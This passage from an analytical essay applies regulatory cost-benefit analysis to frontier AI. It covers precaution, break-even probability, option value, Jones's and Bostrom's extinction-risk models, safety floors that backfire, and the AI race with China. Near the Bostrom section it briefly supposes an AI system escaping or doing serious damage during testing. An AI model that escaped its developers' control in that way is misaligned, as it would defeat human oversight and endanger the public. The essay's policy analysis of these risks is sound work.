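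These replies rebut the presumption that helpful side effects are rare, but a list of examples can't show that they are as common as harmful ones. Both sides would need the study Wiener called for in 1998, which would cover all the outcomes of risk regulation, beneficial and adverse. The criticism also applies mainly to analysts who compare risks only with other risks. A full cost-benefit analysis can include ancillary benefits, as the EPA's analysis of the power plant rule did.

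### The cost of analysis and the cost of error

Wiener asks agencies to keep the sum of *deliberation costs* and *error costs* low. Deliberation costs are the burden of analysis, including the harm people suffer while they wait for a decision, and error costs are the harm from mistaken decisions.

The need to balance the effort of searching for side effects against the harm from missing them is another reason to reject the two maxims that Wiener dislikes. A regulator who took "do no harm" literally would have to search for every possible side effect. One who followed "ignore side effects" would save that effort but let errors grow without limit. Charles Lindblom defended something close to the second maxim in 1959. He thought agencies could safely neglect important consequences of their decisions, because every interest has some other agency looking after it. Wiener replies that many interests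 have no such agency, especially those of the general public and of disadvantaged minorities.

A regulator has to decide whether another study is worth its cost. Suppose a study of one possible side effect would cost $2 million and delay a rule by six months, during which the risk it targets would cause $10 million of damage. The total cost is then $12 million. If the study has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw in time to avoid $200 million of harm, its expected benefit is $20 million, and the regulator should wait. If the chance is 5%, the expected benefit is only $10 million, and the regulator should go ahead without the study.

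It is hard to know whether the chance is 10% or 5%. A regulator needs a rough estimate of a side effect's size to decide whether to study it, and making that estimate is already part of the study. Deciding how long to spend on the estimate also takes time, as does deciding how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Wiener concludes that no formula escapes this regress. Shoppers face the same problem when they decide whether to buy something or keep comparing prices, and they rely on judgement. Wiener suggests that agencies analyse in stages and compare their first guesses about side effects with the results of the fuller studies.

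Who is harmed by a regulator's delay depends on whether the product is legal in the meantime. If it is, a long study leaves people exposed to the risk being studied. If the product needs approval first, as new drugs do, the same study keeps it from people who would benefit. A licensing system for frontier AI would make users wait for new models, while a long debate about whether to regulate leaves the public exposed to whatever dangers the models pose.

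### Harms that resist pricing

The table for the power plant rule puts a dollar value on human lives. Around 2000, the EPA used $6 million per life, in 1999 dollars. The figure values small risks spread over many people. If 100,000 people would each pay $60 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $6 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, preventing the 11,000 annual deaths in Kagan's dissent is worth $66 billion a year, so avoided deaths probably make up most of the rule's benefit.

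Such prices leave out things people care about. Wiener cites a study in which people facing equal chances of death preferred a fatal injury to fatal cancer by a factor of about two. He still favors comparing risks, because a regulator who refuses to compare them ends up making an arbitrary choice.

According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the EPA announced in January that it would stop putting a dollar value on the illness and death that its air pollution rules prevent, while it looked for other methods. The EPA said the dollar values had suggested more certainty than the evidence justified. It would still estimate how much pollution the rules remove. McCabe objects that the agency still puts a dollar value on the costs to industry, so officials can no longer compare the two sides.

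An article on Mondaq partly defends the change on the grounds that Congress wrote the Clean Air Act largely so that the EPA would set limits without weighing industry's costs against priced health benefits, and that the Act greatly improved public health on that basis. This is a reasonable point about what the law requires, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a rule does more harm than good. The usual way to show uncertainty is to give a range, as the EPA did with its estimate of $37–90 billion. If a report gives a precise cost but leaves the benefit blank, readers are likely to assume the benefit is zero.

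Some harms in the AI debate, such as a loss of political freedom, have no accepted price. Under Executive Order 12866, which has governed federal rulemaking since 1993, agencies are to consider both the effects they can quantify and those they can't. An analyst can also use break-even analysis, which means working out how large an unpriced harm would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Circular A-4 in 2026

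Federal agencies use OMB's Circular A-4 as their manual for these calculations. Cordes (2026), who reviewed a later draft for OMB, dates the first version to 2003. The circular covers how to measure costs and benefits, value lives saved, discount future effects and deal with uncertainty, according to PolicyRisk's *OMB Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 version, agencies are also supposed to consider important ancillary benefits along with countervailing risks, and to hold both to the same standard of evidence. Rascoff and Revesz had asked for this equal treatment a year earlier. John Graham, Wiener's co-author, ran the White House office that reviews regulations when the 2003 version came out.

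OMB replaced the circular in November 2023. As *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes, the new version set a default discount rate of 2%, recommended that agencies take a global view of a rule's effects, and let them give more weight to gains and losses for poorer people. All three changes could matter for AI rules. At 2%, $1 billion of harm in 50 years counts as about $370 million today. At 7%, the higher of the two rates in the 2003 version, it counts as about $34 million. A purely national count would also leave out foreigners harmed by an American model.

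The government later rescinded the 2023 version of A-4 but kept the 2023 revision of Circular A-94, a similar guide for federal spending programmes. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, finds this odd. The White House still listed the A-94 revision in May 2026. Agencies therefore appear to be using the 2003 text of A-4 again when they analyse regulations, while the newer guidance still applies to spending.

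Circular A-4 doesn't bind Congress or the states, so it wouldn't apply to a state AI law. It could apply to a new federal AI regulator, even an independent one, because the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out duties for independent regulatory agencies under Executive Order 12866.

Some agencies also have their own requirements. Under a rule that took effect in May 2026, the Department of Transportation must either carry out a cost-benefit analysis or explain why the expected impact or the safety need makes one unnecessary. It may adopt a rule whose costs exceed its measured benefits if it gives reasons. But for each significant new rule, it must identify ten existing burdens to revoke (National Law Review, *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*, 2026). Because this requirement doesn't test net benefit,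 it could block a very good rule or lead the department to repeal ten others that were each worth keeping.

### Who gains and who loses

If a rule has a positive net benefit, the winners gain more than the losers lose. The winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but usually nobody makes them do it. For some rules, the main issue is who gains and who loses. Tax and benefit rules, for example, mostly move money from one person to another. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want the White House to exempt these rules from cost-benefit analysis. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quotes their argument that the required analysis doesn't give useful guidance for such rules.

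Passenger-side airbags are a harsher example of this issue. Wiener notes that the children they killed had no choice and no political voice, while many of the adults they saved had chosen not to wear a seat belt. A regulator who considered only the net number of lives saved would not see this as a problem.

A strict answer is to allow a rule only if everyone it harms is compensated. Wiener thinks this is too demanding, because almost every rule harms someone, and refusing a rule can harm people too. So the total harms and benefits matter, but they can't fully justify a decision that leaves a few people with a severe loss they didn't choose.

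Regulators can take account of the people a rule makes worse off. They can look for a "risk-superior" option, which reduces both the risk the rule targets and the risks it creates, or they can compensate people for the danger they face. Wiener observes that workers who clean up toxic waste are more likely than people living beside an uncleaned site to have accepted the risk and to be paid for it. Graham and Wiener would also let people sue an agency if a risk created by its rule harmed them.

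The 2023 circular's income weighting is another method. Suppose a rule gives rich households $100 million and costs poor households $60 million. It passes the ordinary test by $40 million. If each dollar counts double for the poor households, it fails by $20 million. Choosing a weight is a moral judgement, and so is counting every dollar equally. Income weights would not have solved the airbag problem, though, because the victims were children rather than poor people.

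Wiener also gives supporters of regulation a practical reason to care about the people it harms. He warns that if regulators neglect those people, the public may stop supporting regulation altogether.

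## Deciding when probabilities are unknown and harm may be permanent

The net-benefit formula needs a probability for each harm. For infant seats, the Federal Aviation Administration could take its probabilities from 32 years of accident records. Nobody has such records for the worst outcomes people fear from frontier AI, such as human extinction, because those outcomes have never happened. Both regulating and not regulating could also cause permanent losses. An AI disaster could end humanity, but a rule could leave power in a few hands for good or cause deaths by delaying a cure.

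Agencies have regulated before when probabilities were unknown. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) describes two cases. The Department of Homeland Security issued a rule on travel documents without estimating how much safety it would add, because it did not think past terrorist attacks could predict future ones. The Department of Agriculture issued its mad cow rules without estimating how much illness they would prevent, because it did not know how the infection causes disease in humans.

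Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was above 10%. Jones prefers to assume 1% and treats anything from zero to 2% as plausible.

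Public alarm is a poor guide to how likely a harm is. Viscusi and colleagues asked 812 Americans what they would pay to keep the weedkiller atrazine out of their drinking water. On average, people who thought it put them at risk would pay $229 a year, and people who thought it didn't would pay $83. Those who were unsure would pay $168, about twice as much as those who thought they were safe. In another survey, people would pay $157 a year to remove traces of medicines from their water. That would make sense if the traces killed about 5,100 Americans a year, roughly as many as die in all workplace accidents. In 2011, after the survey, the World Health Organization found no compelling reason for extra treatment. But scientists could compare those traces with the doses doctors prescribe. No similar comparison exists for frontier AI, so nobody can show that the public is overreacting to it in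 the same way.

### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is the main alternative to cost-benefit analysis when evidence is limited. Its weak form is that a lack of proof is not a good reason to leave a possible danger unregulated. Few people object to this, and it is compatible with the net-benefit formula, which weights an uncertain harm by its probability. The strong form requires regulators to restrict anything that might cause serious harm until its promoters show that it is safe. For frontier AI, the weak form could support testing and disclosure, while the strong form would support a ban on training new models until their developers prove them safe.

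Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, argues that the precautionary principle comes close to incoherence. Regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle "condemns the very steps that it seems to require". A ban on AI training might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a cure for a deadly disease or leave the field to less careful developers. The strong form of the principle forbids every action that could cause serious harm, so it rules out both allowing the training and banning it. In practice, people can follow it only by ignoring one set of risks.

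One way to answer Sunstein is to limit the principle to certain kinds of risk. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, whose book he was reviewing, point out that people judge risks by more than the expected number of deaths, and especially dislike risks that are involuntary, uncontrollable, irreversible or catastrophic. A government could reserve precaution for such risks and use ordinary analysis for the rest.

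Sunstein himself accepts a version of the precautionary principle limited to cases where regulators cannot assign probabilities. They might then follow the *maximin* rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This works well when only one option could end in catastrophe. The worst likely result of a disclosure rule is wasted money and some delay, so maximin clearly favours it over accepting a chance of extinction.

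Maximin is much less help with a long global pause. Governments might need worldwide surveillance to enforce one, and the pause might deprive people of technology they needed to survive another disaster. If pausing and not pausing could both end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either. It also ignores probability, so a regulator who always followed it would give up any benefit to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of the worst outcome. The case for taking precautions only against catastrophe is therefore most convincing for measures whose own worst outcome is mild.

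### The two errors in drug approval

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that harms people or by delaying one that would have helped them. More testing reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug will save 1,000 patients a year if it has no hidden defect. It has a 10% chance of a defect that would make it save nobody and kill 3,000 people before doctors notice. Another year of trials would reveal the defect. On average, waiting for the trials would prevent 300 deaths from the drug (10% of 3,000), but 900 patients would die whom the drug could have saved (90% of 1,000), so the regulator should approve it now. Waiting would save more lives only if the chance of a defect were above 25%.

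Regulators see the harm from approving a defective drug more clearly than the harm from delaying a sound one, because the victims are easier to identify. If the defective drug kills 3,000 people, their families and the press can ask who approved it. People who die because of a delay die of a disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved. Even a conscientious official therefore hears much more about bad approvals and has more reason to fear them.

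Viscusi and colleagues found a similar tilt in how American agencies estimate risks. In its guidance on contaminated fish, the Environmental Protection Agency seeks "maximum protection against underestimating risk". A federal working group on the harm from carbon emissions gave a main estimate for 2050 of $69 a tonne and a high one of $212, but no matching low one. Public fear combined with cautious estimates can lead to very expensive decisions. In a sample of 99 toxic-waste sites, the median clean-up cost $10.9 billion for each expected case of cancer prevented, about a thousand times the usual value of preventing one.

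An agency that licensed frontier AI would have the same incentives as a drug regulator. The public would blame it for approving a model that helped someone make a weapon, but not for a medical discovery that came two years late. A developer that sets its own release date has the opposite incentive, because it earns money from an early release and bears only part of the harm to outsiders. Leaving the decision to developers would therefore replace a bias toward delay with a bias toward early release.

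AI also differs from drugs in ways that favour caution. Doctors can stop prescribing a defective drug, which mostly harms people who took it, but nobody can recall an AI model once its files are public, and the model may harm people who never used it.

### Break-even probability

When nobody knows how much a rule reduces a risk, an analyst can at least calculate the *break-even probability*, the smallest reduction in the chance of a harm that would justify the rule's costs.

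Take an invented rule that costs $10 billion a year and targets a harm of $1 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of that harm by one percentage point is worth $10 billion, so the rule must cut it by at least that much. Now suppose that the rule also adds 0.4 points to the yearly chance of a different $1 trillion harm. That countervailing risk costs $4 billion a year, and the rule must cut the first probability by 1.4 points. In general:

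break-even reduction = (yearly cost + added chance of new harm × size of new harm − ancillary benefits) ÷ size of target harm

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption in the second version of the example.

| Change to the example | Required cut in the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 points |
| The new harm is $2 trillion | 1.8 points |
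| The rule costs $50 billion a year | 5.4 points |
| The rule has $4 billion a year of ancillary benefits | 1 point |
| The target harm is $10 trillion | 0.14 points |

Knowing how much a rule must reduce the risk is often enough to reject it. If the yearly chance of the harm is 0.8%, a rule that has to cut it by 1.4 percentage points fails even if it eliminates the risk. If the chance is 10%, the rule has to remove about a seventh of the risk, and people can argue about whether licensing or testing could do that.

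If the harm to be prevented is extinction, a rule needs to reduce the risk only slightly to justify its cost. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, and a $10 billion rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by three in a million. Nobody could measure such a small change. A rule that raised the chance by the same amount would do $10 billion of expected harm on top of its cost. When extinction is at stake, a rule's cost matters far less than whether it raises or lowers the risk.

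Jones uses similar reasoning to ask how much a country should spend on making AI safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most versions of his model, a country should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, and the average across his simulations is above 8%. He counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to distant generations.

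Jones had to assume how much spending would reduce the risk. In his main case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero. His model supports paying for effective safety measures, but a rule that costs 1% of GDP may not be effective.

### Irreversibility and option value

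Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why an irreversible decision needs a stronger justification than a reversible one. They considered whether to develop a piece of land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be in its natural state.

Suppose developing a valley is worth $100 million. Preserving it is worth either $20 million or $160 million, with equal probability, so $90 million on average, and development looks slightly better. But suppose people will know the true value of preservation in a year, and waiting until then to develop costs $5 million. If preservation turns out to be worth $20 million, they develop the valley and get $95 million. If it turns out to be worth $160 million, they preserve the valley and get the full amount. Waiting is therefore worth $127.5 million on average, and the $27.5 million gain over developing at once is the *option value* of waiting.

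This argument can support early limits on frontier AI. A developer can keep a model private now and publish its files later, but cannot take them back once they are published. If another year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, waiting that year to publish has option value.

The argument can also support waiting to legislate, because a licensing system might be hard to repeal. If lawmakers expect to understand the risks much better in two years, they have a reason not to commit themselves now. The argument supports whichever choice keeps more options open, whether that means regulating or waiting.

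Viscusi and colleagues also warn that irreversibility sometimes calls for doing more at the start. A government may build a wide bridge over a motorway today because widening it later, when the road needs another lane, would be expensive. Rules requiring developers to report their tests and accidents may be similar. They are fairly cheap, take time to set up, and provide information for later decisions, including a decision not to regulate AI.

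Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime, and sometimes they can learn only by taking a risk. Viscusi and colleagues illustrate this with a game of two rounds, in which a player chooses between two gambles each time. One has a known 50% chance of winning. The other has an unknown chance that averages 50%. The player should start with the unknown gamble, because a win suggests that its odds are good and a loss is a reason to switch. This strategy produces about 1.08 wins on average, compared with one from playing the known gamble twice. If a loss ends the game, the unknown gamble is still better, with an average of about 0.83 wins compared with 0.75.

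Viscusi and colleagues conclude that experimenting with an uncertain risk is often desirable even when failure would be catastrophic. The game gives only limited support for this conclusion for AI, because both gambles have the same 50% chance of ending the game on the first turn and the player has no safe alternative. A government that can delay a model while researchers study smaller ones has another option.

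### Whether a rule is easier to undo than a catastrophe

People who favour early rules can argue that a bad law, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed. Older rules only partly support this. American regulators relaxed the airbag rules six years after Congress made airbags compulsory, and the 2023 version of the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lasted less than three years. But England kept smallpox vaccination compulsory for 95 years, by the end of which the disease had almost vanished.

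These cases suggest that visible harm helps to get a rule changed, though they are too few to show how long rules usually last. Investigators could count the children airbags killed. If an AI rule mainly delays useful discoveries, its victims will be as hard to identify as the people harmed when a drug is delayed, and lawmakers will feel less pressure to repeal it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes another way a temporary pause could become permanent. Officials might find a reason to extend the pause each time it was due to end, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If those in charge were always fairly young and healthy, they would also have less to lose from waiting than the old and the sick. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single powerful country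 or international body controlled the timing.

A bad rule is easier to reverse than extinction, because even if the rule lasts a century, people will still be alive to repeal it. The argument is weaker for smaller disasters. A country might recover from a $1 trillion accident before it dismantled a licensing system, and a rule that let one group hold power permanently would also be irreversible.

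### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In his simple model, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a fixed yearly risk of extinction. People should keep using it until:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth roughly $250,000, about six times the $40,000 the average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value life more and extra consumption less, so this ratio rises. With a 1% yearly risk, they should stop when it reaches ten.

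How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *risk aversion*. At a risk aversion of one, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. At two or more, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above a fixed ceiling.

| Risk aversion | Best length of use at a 1% yearly risk | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
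|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

With a 2% yearly risk, people should stop at once in all three cases, because the right side of the equation falls to five and the left side is already six. Raising the risk from 1% to 2%, which is small compared with the disagreement among experts, can therefore change the best choice from a 40-year programme to an immediate halt. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up" and offers the model as a way to understand the trade-off, not as a forecast.

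The yearly risk in this model never falls, so a pause does not improve safety. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing. In the corrected results, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

Jones also found an exception to the cautious results, and Bostrom's argument depends on it. If AI helps people live longer, they may reasonably accept much more risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do as people get richer.

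### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom's earlier work helped make human extinction a subject of academic study, so his 2026 paper surprised many of his readers. In it, he compares building *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

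His simplest calculation starts from an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching superintelligence immediately therefore increases life expectancy if:

(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any chance below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on what people expect to gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. If instead people cared 3% less about each successive year, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 44% under Bostrom's formula.

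A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, after more safety research. Each year of waiting gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying first, which is a loss only if the launch would have gone well. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A year's wait then lowers the risk by about two points, and costs about two points as well (2.5% × 80%). The best delay is therefore short, at about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by about five points and costs only 1.25, so a much longer delay makes sense. Bostrom's results without discounting include these:

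| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

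In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Extinction would mean they never live, and many people alive today care about that. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied there that he was examining one moral view among several. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their living citizens than everyone who might ever live.

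Governments do not ignore the distant future, though Bostrom is probably right about where most public money goes. In 2004, a federal court ruled that 10,000 years was too short a period for the Environmental Protection Agency to plan for safety at a nuclear waste site in Nevada. Viscusi and colleagues think the ruling was unreasonable. But even a government that cares much less about future people than about its citizens can regard extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Giving future people even a small weight could therefore make much longer delays worthwhile.

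Häggström also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. A surgeon likewise needs the patient's consent, even for an operation that would raise life expectancy. Bostrom's simplest calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for centuries. Few people would accept the second option on everyone's behalf. Bostrom's later models are more cautious because they give less weight to very long lives, but they do not settle who may impose the risk.

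The advice to hurry and then pause also has practical weaknesses. In Bostrom's models, the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so developers can study the finished system safely. If the system could escape or do serious damage during testing, there would be less reason to rush to that stage. The pause also depends on a developer being far enough ahead to stop. Bostrom says any lead is currently a matter of months, so a developer that paused for longer would need its rivals to pause too.

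## How an AI safety rule can raise the risk it targets

A rule that slows the leading developers while their rivals keep going might pass the lead to less careful companies and put everyone in more danger. Critics also say that companies could leave safety to one another, that a pause could end in a sudden leap in AI capabilities, or that paperwork could replace safety research. Rules on frontier AI are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and estimates of how closely developers follow one another.

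### A safety floor that lowers safety

Many AI products pass through two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular job, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one company or both. Their model runs in this order:

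1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make the model, starting from zero.
4. The specialist can make it safer still.
5. They sell the product and share the revenue. If either company drops out before the sale, both get nothing.

Safer products bring in more money, but each further improvement costs more than the one before. In the simplest version, safety is the product's only feature, and the profits are:

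developer's profit = s × r × final safety − c₀ × (developer's safety)²

specialist's profit = (1 − s) × r × final safety − c₁ × (final safety − developer's safety)²

Here s is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs.

Suppose r is 2, both cost figures are 1, and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, each company adds 0.5 of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's total safety is 1.0.

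Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.8 for the specialist alone, when the product is already at 1.0. The developer can then invest nothing, knowing that the law will make the specialist bring the product up to 0.8. The developer loses 0.2 of revenue but saves 0.25 of costs. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it complies, and final safety falls to 0.8. Adding a floor of 0.6 for the developer prevents this. The specialist again finds it worth adding 0.5, and safety rises to 1.1.

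| Floors | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer 0.6, specialist 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Developer 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, a safety floor on the specialist alone backfires only if it lies between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved if it invested nothing, so it keeps investing as before. Above 1.0, the law makes the product safer than it would have been without the floor, though the specialist may make no profit.

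Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak safety floor on the specialist backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. They also simulated 49,686 games in which companies invest in both safety and performance. Some floors backfired there too, when they were just below the unregulated level of safety and fell mostly on the specialist.

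The example above fixes the revenue share, but in the paper, the companies bargain over it once they know the rule. That can prevent the backfire. With a floor of 0.8 and an equal split, the two companies together earn 0.96. If they gave the developer slightly under 40% of revenue instead, it would invest less at first and so save less by stopping. It would then keep investing, final safety would return to 1.0, and the companies would together earn about 1.48. A floor can still backfire with bargaining, but in the paper's example the effect is small. A floor of 0.49 lowers safety by 2% from its unregulated level of 0.5.

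### Why companies might want a floor

With the floors of 0.6 and 1.2 in the last row of the table, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would with no rule. In their second result, Laufer and colleagues prove that floors slightly above what the companies would choose for themselves can always achieve this, again unless one company takes all the revenue.

The companies cannot reach this outcome through a promise alone. Once the developer has invested 0.6, the specialist earns the most by adding 0.5 instead of the 0.6 it promised. The developer expects this and invests less. A legal floor makes the promise binding. Floors set too high erase the gains, and with floors of 2 and 4 neither company would make any profit.

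This gives companies an honest reason to ask for regulation, so a company that asks for it may not be trying to shut out competitors, which is what David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. But the model has no rival developers, so we can't use it to rule out that motive.

The model can't show that any actual law backfires, either. It treats safety as a single number that customers pay for and that either company can raise in the same way. But a company that builds a medical chatbot may be unable to remove the underlying model's ability to help someone make a weapon, and its customers may not pay extra to protect strangers. The formulas also leave out harm to outsiders, so a fall in safety from 1.0 to 0.8 can't be translated into a number of people hurt.

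The finding that a safety rule can backfire is a problem mainly for people who, like Howard, want to regulate the uses of AI but not its development. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI put duties on the developer.

### Models with competition

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells to several competing firms, and finds that a safety floor does not backfire. Its result differs from that of Laufer and colleagues because the firms respond differently when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, each firm has a preferred level of safety and tops up whatever the developer provides to reach it. A floor below that level changes nothing, because the firms were already making up the difference, while a floor above it raises safety. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds the same 0.5 whatever level of safety the developer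 reaches, so the developer has a reason to invest until a floor makes its investment unnecessary.

Very strict floors can still cause harm in Tsoy's model, because firms may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy considers everyday failures such as toxic language and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. The two papers disagree about whether weak floors backfire, and we can learn little from either about the dangers that frontier AI rules target.

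Other economists have modelled those dangers as a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company wants to finish first. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. Gan's main results are:

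| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None: the companies finish in 18 months | 75% |
| Every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5% | 54% |
| A common limit on research: the companies finish in 69 months | 4% |

Gan's 75% assumption comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at any one figure.

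In this model, if only one company adopts the common limit, its rivals also slow down somewhat. The risk still falls, but by less than if all three companies adopted the limit.

Gan also identifies a case in which slowing down raises the risk. Some danger comes from training a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet, and some accumulates each month that capable models are in use. If training poses no danger, and the danger from use does not grow as models become more capable, slower development only exposes people for longer. This conclusion depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If more capable models stay dangerous afterwards, finishing sooner would not end the exposure.

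*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two rival firms would hold back without any rule. Each firm earns more as its AI improves, but if the better of the two AIs gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms race if disaster is unlikely enough, hold back if it is likely enough, and may do either in between.

Firms find it harder to hold back from racing when they can hide what they have built until they release it, because one firm can then build a large lead before its rival reacts. A law that delayed release without requiring developers to disclose what they had built could therefore backfire by giving them more time to race in secret.

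### Whether less careful developers would take the lead

The argument that a rule would hand the lead to less careful developers has five premises:

1. The rule slows the developers it covers.
2. Developers it doesn't cover keep going at nearly the same speed.
3. They overtake before the rule ends or extends to them.
4. They are less careful than the developers they overtake.
5. The danger they add is greater than the danger the rule removes.

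The online essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines that the United States shuts down its AI companies and researchers move to countries such as India and Australia. One to four years later, the technology is back where it was, but in places where people are less concerned about safety. The essay offers this scenario as an illustration, not a forecast.

American politicians usually have China in mind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes slowing frontier AI development, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked people in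 Washington how big a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

Late-2026 estimates of the American lead over China agree fairly well. The careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate by the AI research group Epoch that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open models were three to six months behind the frontier, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine. The Chinese and open-model comparisons overlap because most leading Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download.

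The argument depends on how fast the followers would advance if the leaders slowed down, but these figures only measure how far behind they are while the leaders are advancing quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They train their models on the outputs of American ones, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and hear about promising ideas early. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

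If American developers halve their speed and Chinese developers keep theirs, a lead of six and a half months disappears in 13 months. If the Chinese developers also slow down by a quarter, because they have less to copy, the lead lasts 26 months. A complete halt in the United States would end the lead much sooner, although Chinese developers would have nobody to copy once they caught up.

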